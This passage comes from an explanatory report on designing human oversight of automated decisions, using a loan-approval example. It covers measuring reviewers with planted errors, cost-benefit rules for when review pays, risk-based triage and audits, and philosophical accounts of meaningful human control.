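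Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, suggests roughly how much the validators could have corrected. Among former inmates who reoffended, the full version of RisCanvi had rated 81% as low or medium risk for general reoffending. These cases made up about 24% of all the ratings in that sample. If validators changed 5% of all ratings and every change corrected one of these cases, they would have corrected only about a fifth of them. The comparison is rough, because a medium rating isn't clearly an error and no validator can know who will reoffend. The tool's cut-offs also reduce wrongful high-risk ratings but miss more people who reoffend.

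Rules about overriding can also distort the override rate. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger that an abuser poses to a woman who has reported violence. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) cites a 2022 audit by the organisation Eticas, which reported that officers changed about 5% of the ratings. Officers may only raise a rating, and they must write an extra report to justify the change. The 5% therefore excludes cases where an officer thought the danger was lower than VioGén's estimate.

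Staff override some tools much more often. In 16% of cases involving Black offenders, Canadian prison staff set a lower security level than the rating scale indicated, and in 9% they set a higher one, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca. These rates show that staff depart from the scale, but not whether they were right to.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

An organisation can measure its reviewers' hit rate directly by planting errors in cases where it already knows the right answer. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests, using invented failures, known bad outputs or replays of past near misses. The lender could run such a test as follows.

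1. **Prepare the errors.** The lender creates 50 files with wrong decisions of the kinds it worries about, such as misread seasonal contracts. For files from its own history, experienced staff first establish the right decision with plenty of time and all the documents.
2. **Hide them in the normal queue.** The files look like any others, and officers know that tests happen but not when. Spreading 50 errors over a month raises the error rate only from 2% to about 2.5%. Putting them all into one week would roughly double that week's rate, which could itself push up the hit rate.
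3. **Protect applicants.** No test decision reaches a real person, and an officer's response to a replayed case can't change the original applicant's loan.
4. **Count the catches.** If officers catch 30 of the 50 errors, their hit rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors.
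5. **Measure false alarms.** The lender also needs files on which the system was right. If officers overturn 15 of 500 such decisions, their false-alarm rate is 3%, plus or minus about 1.5 points. Even the low end of that range is above the 1.2% at which officers with a 60% hit rate begin to create more mistakes than they correct.
6. **Repeat the test without time pressure.** If officers catch 45 of 50 similar errors when they have as long as they like, the normal workload is probably the problem. If they still catch only about 30, they may need better information or training.

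Small tests measure particular kinds of error imprecisely. With ten misread contracts among the 50 files, a hit rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so the lender would have to combine several months of results. Planted errors also cover only failures that someone thought of, so a good score doesn't show that officers would notice a new one.

The lender should also check whether officers report patterns of errors. In the heart-sound trial, many physicians rejected wrong answers without mentioning that the AI had got worse. The lender could plant several similar errors close together and see whether anyone escalates the pattern.

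### Setting a workload limit

Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of cases each reviewer handles in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. To see whether reviewers are coping, an organisation would track approvals per hour, time spent on each case and how long cases have been waiting, as well as how often reviewers escalate cases, override the system and catch planted errors. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues don't specify a limit, and the right one will differ between store card and mortgage decisions.

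The lender can look for its own limit by running the planted-error test at different workloads. If officers catch about the same share of the planted errors at 36 files a day as at 20, but far fewer at 60, the limit should be between 36 and 60. Review times alone can't show where the limit is, because a file can stay open for ten minutes while the officer does something else. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can read an application and its documents in five seconds.

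The age of the queue matters most when decisions take effect unless an officer vetoes them within a set time. If refusals go out after an hour and the oldest unread file has waited two, some refusals have taken effect before any officer opened the file. To prevent this, the lender would have to hold decisions automatically once the queue gets too old. If an officer must approve each decision, a long queue delays applicants instead, which may push managers to demand faster reviews.

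An officer who spends six hours a day reviewing files at ten minutes each can read 36 a day, or 720 in a month of 20 working days. Reading all 10,000 applications at that pace would take 14 officers. A lender with three officers could read 2,160 and would have to choose which ones.

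## Setting the amount of review by risk

The right amount of review depends on how much harm an AI system's errors do and how reliably reviewers correct them. A lender whose officers can't read every file could hire more officers, but this could leave applicants worse off because officers also overturn correct decisions.

### Five components of risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and both vary from file to file. A system that is wrong in 2% of all cases may be wrong in 12% of cases involving people with irregular incomes, so the lender needs to estimate probability separately for each kind of file. It also needs to estimate severity separately for each kind of loan.

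Reversibility matters because even if a lender corrects a refusal a week later, someone else may already have bought the house. Detectability is the chance that someone notices an error before it does harm. Lenders eventually discover wrong approvals through missed payments, but they have no record showing that people they wrongly refused would have repaid. The number of people affected matters because a faulty model can misread every contract of a certain kind, while a tired officer misreads one.

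Combining these components into one score can hide a serious problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves that a weighted average can favour a system that does worse on the most critical component. It recommends a separate maximum error rate for each critical kind of error. The lender could be 98% accurate overall and still wrongly refuse most seasonal workers, which a separate limit for seasonal contracts would reveal.

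### A matrix for choosing oversight

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, offer a simple way to choose a type of oversight based on risk. They rate a system's influence, meaning how much its output counts compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision, which covers severity, probability and detectability. The two ratings together give a risk level, shown here with the oversight they recommend.

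| Influence of the system | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk: in or on the loop | Medium-high risk: in the loop | High risk: in command |
| Medium | Low-medium risk: on the loop | Medium risk: in or on the loop | Medium-high risk: in the loop |
| Low | Low risk: on the loop | Low-medium risk: on the loop | Medium risk: in or on the loop |

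Under human-in-command oversight, a person makes the decision and the system only helps them make it. Medium risk falls under two types of oversight, and the matrix doesn't specify which one applies.

Loan approval scores high on both scales. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's worked example, a loan officer makes the final decision on each application, considers circumstances such as temporary hardship, and can pause the system if it shows systematic bias. But elsewhere they write that credit approval typically needs in-the-loop review, one level lower.

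The matrix rests on the assumption that riskier decisions need more human involvement. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate this with three scenarios but don't test it, and one of their examples counts against it. They want a human to confirm or control safety-critical manoeuvres in self-driving cars, such as avoiding a collision. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a driver might need to notice a prompt and respond. A crash could be fatal, yet waiting for confirmation would make one more likely. People can reduce that risk more effectively by testing the car beforehand, restricting where it drives and studying its near misses.

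The matrix also does not account for how well reviewers perform. An organisation could follow it exactly and still assign its most dangerous decisions to reviewers who make those decisions worse.

### When reviewing a case pays

A simple calculation can account for the reviewer's skill. Let p be the chance that the system's output is wrong, H the reviewer's hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. L is the loss from an uncorrected error, M is the loss from a wrong override and c is the cost of one review.

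Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the organisation pays c, the reviewer misses a share 1 − H of the errors, and the reviewer overturns a share F of the right outputs. The expected loss becomes c + p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)FM. Review pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

**pHL − (1 − p)FM > c**

The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the second is the harm the reviewer causes. The cost c should include delays as well as wages, because time spent on one file holds up the others in the queue, as *Queue & AI* (2026) points out.

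Suppose each kind of mistake costs €5,000 and a review costs €20. The lender's officers catch 60% of errors and overturn 3% of right decisions. On an average file, a review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × €5,000 = €60 of harm, causes 0.98 × 0.03 × €5,000 = €147 of harm and costs €20. The lender loses €107 per file, or about €1.07 million a month if officers review everything.

If the lender can flag 1,000 files that contain 120 of the 200 errors, each flagged file has a 12% chance of containing an error. On average, reviewing a flagged file then prevents €360 of harm, causes €132 of harm and costs €20, for a net gain of €208. The same officers therefore produce a gain of about €208,000 a month. Wrong decisions fall from 200 to about 154, whereas reviewing every file raises them to 374.

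A simpler rule, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls the standard cost-loss model, is to review whenever the chance of an error exceeds c/L. For the lender, c/L is 0.4%, so under this rule it would review all 10,000 files. The threshold is so low because the rule assumes reviewers are perfect. With these officers, review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above (c + FM)/(HL + FM), or about 5.4%.

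The next table changes one part of the example at a time. The last row uses rates from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings.

| Assumptions | Review pays above this chance of error | Reviewing all 10,000 files | Reviewing 1,000 flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.4% | −€1,070,000 | +€208,000 |
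| Both mistakes cost €500 | 11.1% | −€287,000 | +€2,800 |
| Both mistakes cost €50,000 | 4.8% | −€8,900,000 | +€2,260,000 |
| A wrong override costs only €1,000 | 1.7% | +€106,000 | +€314,000 |
| Officers overturn only 0.5% of right decisions | 1.5% | +€155,000 | +€318,000 |
| Hit rate 44%, false-alarm rate 10% | 19.3% | −€4,660,000 | −€196,000 |

If both kinds of mistake were ten times as harmful, reviewing everything would be far worse, because the officers create more errors than they correct. This contradicts the assumption behind the matrix. Higher stakes justify more review only if the reviewers do more good than harm on those cases, or if missing an error is much worse than a wrong override. A missed brain haemorrhage, for example, can be much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

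Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a lot, but if officers do it just by becoming more reluctant to overturn decisions, they will also catch fewer errors. The officers who made the fewest mistakes in the earlier signal detection example caught 45 errors and overturned 19 right decisions. They avoided a net 26 mistakes, worth €130,000, which is less than the €200,000 it costs to review every file. To get a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and still catch 60% of errors, the lender would need officers who are better at telling wrong decisions from right ones.

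The results also depend on whose losses L includes. A wrong refusal may cost the lender only some interest, while the applicant may lose a home or a business. If L leaves out the applicant's loss, the lender will conclude that reviewing refusals is rarely worthwhile. Any figure for that loss involves a value judgment, so the lender should try several and see whether its decision changes.

### Choosing which files to flag

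*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how much a reviewer's input is expected to improve the decision. This can differ from ranking them by the system's uncertainty, because an officer may have nothing to add to some files on which the system is unsure. For the lender, a file with an unread employment contract might deserve review more than a borderline file whose documents the system has already interpreted correctly.

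The officers may also do worse on flagged files than on ordinary ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 test questions that went to people because the AI had low confidence. The better of two forms of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong. The lender should therefore measure H and F on flagged files alone. If its officers wrongly overturn more than about 7.7% of the correct decisions on these files, the €208,000 gain disappears.

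The chance of error that triggers a review can differ between a system's possible outputs. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed for illustration that missing a dangerous day is 100 times as bad as paying for a review, and that a false alarm is three times as bad as paying for one. If the expert is always right, they should check a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a "dangerous" prediction only when that chance is above 33%. A lender that considers wrong refusals worse than wrong approvals could set a lower threshold for reviewing refusals.

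Yu and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first one's errors. It ranked them slightly better than the first model's own confidence did, but a simple confidence rule led to lower losses, at 0.416 review units a day compared with 0.567. The study covers only one river task, so simple rules may not be best in general, but the result gives the lender a reason to compare any elaborate flagging model with a simple one on total losses.

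The best evidence for matching review to risk comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for more than 105,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false-positive rate was the same. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, which cut the reading workload by 44.3%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

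The trial tested triage and detection help together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A radiologist still read every mammogram, which makes the trial stronger evidence for reducing double review than for leaving cases unreviewed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, found that triage consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second reader with AI, however, may just move the work to the people who settle disagreements.

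### Auditing the files nobody flagged

In the lender's example, the 9,000 unflagged files still contain 80 errors. Reviewing them all in the usual way would lose the lender about €142 per file, because fewer than 1% contain an error. But if nobody reviews any, the lender can't know whether there are 80 errors or 800. The lender can estimate the number with a random audit, which examines a small sample thoroughly.

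The US food benefits programme SNAP uses random samples in this way. Every month, state auditors re-examine the files of randomly chosen households, interview those households again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate. From October 2027, a 2025 law will require states with a rate of 6% or more to pay part of the benefit costs.

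*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated how states could find errors before paying benefits. Choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags for specific discrepancies. The size of this advantage depends on assumptions, including that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file. The simulation also assumes that AI can't flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. An audit that only rereads the file would miss them too, so the lender's auditors should sometimes contact applicants or employers.

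If the lender audits 300 unflagged files a month and spends half an hour on each, it should expect to find two or three errors. If it found nine, the unflagged files would probably hold about 270 errors, and the lender would need to change its flagging rule. At €60 per file, the audit costs €18,000, a small part of the gain from reviewing flagged files. A second officer should confirm each suspected error before the lender changes a decision, because the auditors' false alarms would otherwise create new mistakes.

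Finding no errors in a sample would not show that the other files have none. With 80 errors among the 9,000 files, a sample of 300 has about a 7% chance of missing them all. If n independent cases contain no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 300 files the limit is about 1%, so there could still be about 90 errors a month. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 2,995 cases without an error, and more if the cases resemble one another.

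The work also has to fit the available time. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), this means that the number of outputs times the time needed for each must not exceed the reviewers' total time. The lender's 1,000 flagged files take 167 hours and its 300 audits take 150. Three officers with 120 hours each can do both and have 43 hours left.

A new system has no track record to base these numbers on, so an organisation can start with full review and reduce it as evidence comes in. Utah is testing such a schedule with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy. The AI can't renew controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician. The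 company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

In the first five months, reviewing physicians who worked for Doctronic agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and considered 31% of its decisions not to renew overly cautious. The state has since started an independent review. Even if the physicians had found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. That rate might be acceptable for a harmless delay but not for a fatal drug interaction. The number of cases needed before review can be reduced should therefore depend on the worst plausible error.

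### When no feasible review is good enough

Some errors cost too little to justify review. If HL is no more than c, review can't save more than it costs, even when the system is certain to be wrong. For the lender's officers, this applies to errors that cost less than about €33. A system whose errors do serious harm that reviewers can't reliably prevent is a harder problem.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends setting the maximum error rates and the available review capacity before the final test. If no flagging threshold meets all the limits, the system isn't fit to process cases autonomously. The organisation must not relax the limits after seeing the results, because it might be tempted to accept whatever the system achieved as good enough.

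The organisation may still be able to change the conditions:

- It can improve the system. Halving the lender's error rate would prevent 100 errors a month, worth €500,000, which is more than it gains by reviewing flagged files. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that a weaker AI model with an AI reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone, and neither let any errors through. The test covered only 20 sets of documents and no human reviewers.
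- It can improve the reviewers' tools. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court claims that defendants hadn't answered. Those with an AI assistant were about five percentage points more accurate and also faster.
- It can make errors less harmful. The lender could hold an applicant's offer open during an appeal, so that a wrong refusal costs a few days instead of a house.
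- It can restrict the system to cases it handles well, such as applicants with regular salaries, and let people decide the rest.

Sending every unfamiliar case to a person works only if people have the time and skill to handle it. Yu and colleagues tried this with a program that detected when river data looked unlike the training data. At ten other river stations it flagged every case, so experts would have had to review them all. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of these stations, but that result assumed the experts were perfect and unlimited in number.

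Before abandoning a system, the organisation also has to consider what would replace it. If officers working alone were 90% accurate, as assumed earlier, they would make five times as many wrong decisions as the system. The lender could still have good reason to withdraw the system if its errors fell on one group or did unusually severe harm, but returning to human decisions wouldn't automatically be safer.

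### Can review make a superior system worse?

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA, in an article titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that doctors who correct a superior AI system will probably make its results worse. They reason that language models already match or beat physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic diseases, and that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for at least some medical work by 2030.

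Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two studies comparing AI with physicians or standard care. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In the other, a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

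For the second premise, the article cites the analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. In that review, teams of physicians and AI didn't outperform AI alone, but this doesn't show that the physicians did harm. The article attributes such results to people's distrust of algorithms, which seems strongest among experts, and to the loss of skill that comes from relying on AI.

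Emanuel gives a more direct reason in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). He argues that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. The review rule supports this. If missing an error is as bad as overturning a right answer, doctors who catch 60% of such a system's errors must overturn fewer than about six in 10,000 of its right answers for review to do more good than harm, even if their time is free.

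Critics mostly dispute the first premise. The cardiologist Eric Topol objects that the studies weren't based on real-world medicine, so the case "remains unproven". *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* adds that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always help patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failure. That trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't show how AI would do alone.

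Emanuel and colleagues accept that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and say that rules on liability, regulation and payment make real-world tests difficult. Two of them also have financial interests in the outcome. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online care provider. These interests are another reason to want independent trials, though they don't refute the argument.

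The argument is strongest against having doctors check every output with no more information than the AI had, but it doesn't show that all review is harmful. The lender's officers make results worse when they review every file, but improve them when they review only the flagged files, where the system is right just 88% of the time. A doctor may also notice something in the examination room that the AI was never given. Even a system that does better without case-by-case correction needs people to audit it, because otherwise nobody would know if it stopped doing better.

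### Decisions owed to a human

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, insists that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people, and that practising medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. This argument could hold even if AI made fewer mistakes.

Under the review rule, a human decision is valuable only for the losses it prevents. A rival view is that people are owed a human decision-maker in some cases, whatever the expected loss. Kandikatla and Radeljić hold that AI should support professional judgment, not replace it, in areas such as health care and criminal justice, because these involve ethical complexity, accountability and human dignity. For instance, a defendant facing prison may be owed a judge who can listen, understand what prison would mean for them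 and answer for the sentence, and a program might do none of these things even if it had a lower error rate.

Someone who thinks this claim can be weighed against others could add a value V for the human decision to the left side of the rule. Reviewing every loan file would be justified if V were at least €107 per applicant. Someone who thinks the claim is absolute would require a human decision whatever the value of V, and use the rule only to organise the rest of the work.

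Honouring the claim to a human judge can harm people, however. If the lender's officers review every file, 174 more decisions a month are wrong than with no review. The people affected can object that they were owed a correct decision, and that a human's involvement is little comfort if that human made the mistake. For a store card, this objection seems stronger than the claim to a human judge. Whether it is also stronger in a criminal trial is much less clear, because there the state condemns someone as well as predicting what they will do.

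The claim doesn't support nominal oversight either, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a file and clicks "approve" hasn't listened to the applicant. If people are owed human judgment, they are owed someone with the time to hear them and the power to change the result. The lender can't provide that 10,000 times a month with three officers. It could offer it to refused applicants who ask, which would avoid imposing the officers' extra errors on people who prefer the system's decision. Letting people choose is harder to defend for prison sentences, because the public may also have an interest in having a person answer for the sentence.

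## From moral reasons to requirements that can be checked

The lender's error counts can't show whether its decisions respect moral considerations. Suppose an applicant missed two payments in the month after their partner died and has paid on time since. If two missed payments are grounds for refusal under the lender's criteria, refusing this applicant isn't counted as an error. To monitor such a consideration, the lender has to work out what respecting it would look like in its decisions, then check for that.

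### Meaningful human control

An influential account of how a machine can respect people's moral reasons comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of UN talks, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

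Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to give it a precise meaning. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are morally responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see every reason to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to act on it, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control:

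- Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons were different, its behaviour would be different.
- Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, so a record of good results doesn't establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, the lender's system might have approved most bereaved applicants only because they happened to have large savings.

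Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. The lender would have the same problem if the vendor's engineers knew that the model doesn't use applicants' letters, while the lender's credit manager took responsibility for the model's decisions but believed that it did use them.

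A system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over the weapon. By the same logic, a lender that wanted to get rid of bereaved customers could have meaningful control over a system that reliably found and refused them. The conditions therefore help with monitoring only after someone has decided which reasons the system should track.

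### Proximal and distal reasons

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders reasons by how close they are to an action. A proximal reason, such as a driver's intention to brake now, bears on one action at about the time it happens. A distal reason, such as a plan, a social norm or a value, is broader and further removed from the action.

A self-driving car can respond to every proximal reason and still fail to track a distal one. It might slow down, merge and give way when it should, yet take a fast and risky route even though the driver planned to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the lender's system could weigh the income, debts and missed payments in each file as its designers intended, but over a year refuse nearly everyone who had recently lost a partner, despite the lender's policy of helping customers through temporary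 hardship.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a system should act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy asks to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control, because safety is a more distal reason than her wish to drive. This rule works well here, but it would work badly if someone had ranked punctuality above safety, so people still have to decide which reasons matter most.

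### Whose reasons count?

Suppose the lender's credit manager refuses bereaved applicants because their files take longer to process. A system that copied this habit would track the manager's reasons perfectly. But the manager's wish to save time is a motivating reason, meaning a consideration that someone acts on. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must instead track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action, whether or not anyone acts on them.

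This is a problem for the idea that tracking shows who is responsible. On many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, anything that would make the world better is a reason for everyone. If the applicant's bereavement is equally a reason for the manager, the vendor and the regulator to be lenient, then a system that responds to it could be tracking the reasons of any of them. Veluwenkamp concludes that such theories are incompatible with using tracking to assign responsibility.

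Baum and colleagues reply that many of people's reasons come from their roles. A supervisor has reasons to make time for students that a passing stranger doesn't have. A credit manager has a particular duty to consider applicants' circumstances, so a system that responds to those circumstances is tracking the manager's reasons. Baum and colleagues concede that their account applies only where someone has a suitable role. It also leaves conflicts within a role, since the credit manager must also protect the lender's money. But the lender can monitor its decisions without settling this dispute. It needs normative reasons to judge whether the decisions are acceptable, and it can use tracing to identify who is responsible for them.

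It is harder to decide how many normative reasons a system should consider. A system that weighed all of them would end up supervising people's lives. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will gamble away a child's college fund. It's doubtful that the car should refuse, even though the trip is a terrible idea. A lender faces a milder version of this problem when someone can afford a loan but wants to spend it on an extravagant wedding.

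### Four properties to design for

One way to limit the reasons is to define in advance which moral questions a system should deal with. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) consider this one of four properties necessary for tracking and tracing. Their examples are automated cars and AI-based hiring, but all four properties apply to the lender.

1. **A moral operating domain.** Engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought to operate, given the values at stake. The lender could let its system decide ordinary applications, keep it from judging what people spend their loans on, and send every file that mentions a recent death to an officer.
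2. **Compatible representations.** People and the AI need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, an employer and a program may mean different things by "competence". At the lender, an officer may call a farm worker's income stable because it returns every spring, while the model counts only people paid in each of the past 12 months.
3. **Ability and authority.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. For the lender's officers, this comes close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer.
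4. **Links between decisions and effects.** Whoever makes a morally significant choice about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, anyone examining a bad outcome should be able to find the human choices behind it. If the lender refuses a bereaved applicant, its records should show who decided that two missed payments justify refusal, and why.

Engineers, designers and philosophers developed the four properties through discussion and did not test them on a working system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system entirely lacking any one of the properties would not be under meaningful human control, but that having all four wouldn't guarantee such control. Each property is a matter of degree, and the researchers don't specify how much is enough.

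### Changing one fact in a loan file

A study of Tesla drivers suggests that a lender can't reliably find out whether its system tracks people's reasons by asking the people who use it. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched interviews with 99 drivers for remarks about how the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept its lane, and judged whether it had done what the driver wanted. In 13 of the 54 remarks that described the car as safe, it had not done what the driver wanted. Some drivers felt safe because they could quickly take over, and others assumed that the car knew better. All 37 remarks that described the car as unsafe involved one that had not done what the driver wanted, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers judged both safety and the car's behavior from the same remarks. The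 study also covered only proximal reasons, such as when to brake.

The definition of tracking suggests a more direct test, which is to change one morally relevant fact, keep everything else the same and see whether the system behaves differently. The lender could test the system's response to bereavement as follows.

1. **Write down the expected result.** The lender decides beforehand what the fact should change. It might expect the system to send the file to an officer instead of refusing the loan. The final decision doesn't have to change, because a bereavement may justify a closer look without justifying a loan.
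2. **Choose suitable files.** A death in the family can excuse missed payments but can't make an unaffordable loan affordable. The lender therefore picks 100 refused applications that would have succeeded without the missed payments.
3. **Make three versions of each file.** One stays as it was. Another gains a letter and a death certificate showing that the applicant's partner died just before the missed payments. The third gains papers of similar length about a change of address.
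4. **Run them through the whole process.** In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the system includes the people and procedures around the software. A model with no input for bereavement can't respond to it, but the lender still passes if a clerk reads the letter and stops the refusal. The test needs the same precautions as planted errors.
5. **Compare the results.** Suppose none of the original files reaches an officer, 60 do with the bereavement letter and 55 do with the change of address. The process is then responding mostly to the presence of a letter, much as the wolf program responded to snow.
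6. **Vary the background.** The lender repeats the test with applicants of different ages, differently worded letters and different kinds of loan, because a response that occurs only in one setting may depend on something other than the bereavement.

The lender also has to check the direction of any change. A model might learn that bereaved households often lose an income, and give them lower scores as a result. It would then be responding to the bereavement, but in a way that hurts the applicant. That response isn't always mistaken. Baum and colleagues adopt as a working assumption the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. The death of a partner is a reason to excuse past missed payments, but if the partner was going to pay half of each instalment, it is also a reason to doubt that the applicant can afford the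 loan. The lender therefore has to set the expected result according to the details of each file.

Changing only the letter can make a file unrealistic, since a real bereavement often changes household income too. The lender can run one version that changes only the letter, to isolate the effect of the bereavement, and another that also changes the income, to show what would happen to an actual applicant.

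Changing a fact tests only part of tracking, because the system should also respond when people's reasons change. Suppose the lender made allowances for payments missed within six months of a death, and its managers now extend the period to 12 months. The lender can rerun the files of applicants who missed payments nine months after a death. If the system still automatically refuses these applicants, it is tracking the old policy. A model trained on past decisions may well do this until someone retrains it or adds a rule.

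Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be imperfect and that people may need to agree on a reasonable threshold for each purpose, but they don't set one themselves. A lender might tolerate a few missed letters if applicants can easily appeal, but a weapon that even occasionally overlooked children at a target would be harder to accept. The test also covers only the facts that someone thought to change, so a system that passes it for bereavement may still fail for divorce, eviction or a flood.

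### From value to norm to requirement

The lender can't run every file in three versions, so for everyday monitoring it needs requirements that a program can check on real decisions. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes a hierarchy for deriving such requirements, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Each norm exists for the sake of a value and spells out what that value means in a particular context, and each requirement does the same for a norm.

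*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) uses this hierarchy to monitor AI systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. In an interpretation stage, people turn values into norms, and norms into limits on the system's inputs and outputs. Each step down to a norm takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". In an observation stage, a monitor checks whether the system stays within those limits, which form the "glass box" of the title. The checks must be precise enough for a machine to carry out, run quickly, and need little computation.

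Their main example is a system that decides on mortgages. The table shows three of its paths from value to requirement.

| Value | Norm | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between bank and customer | Customers should get a mortgage they can afford | The system doesn't refuse a mortgage as unaffordable if the payments are below 30% of expected income |
| Fairness between customers | Similar customers should get the same decision | Decisions match if customers are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes are within $100 and their loans are within $5,000 |
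| Privacy | The bank should learn no more than the tax agency knows | The system receives only data that the customer also gives the tax agency |

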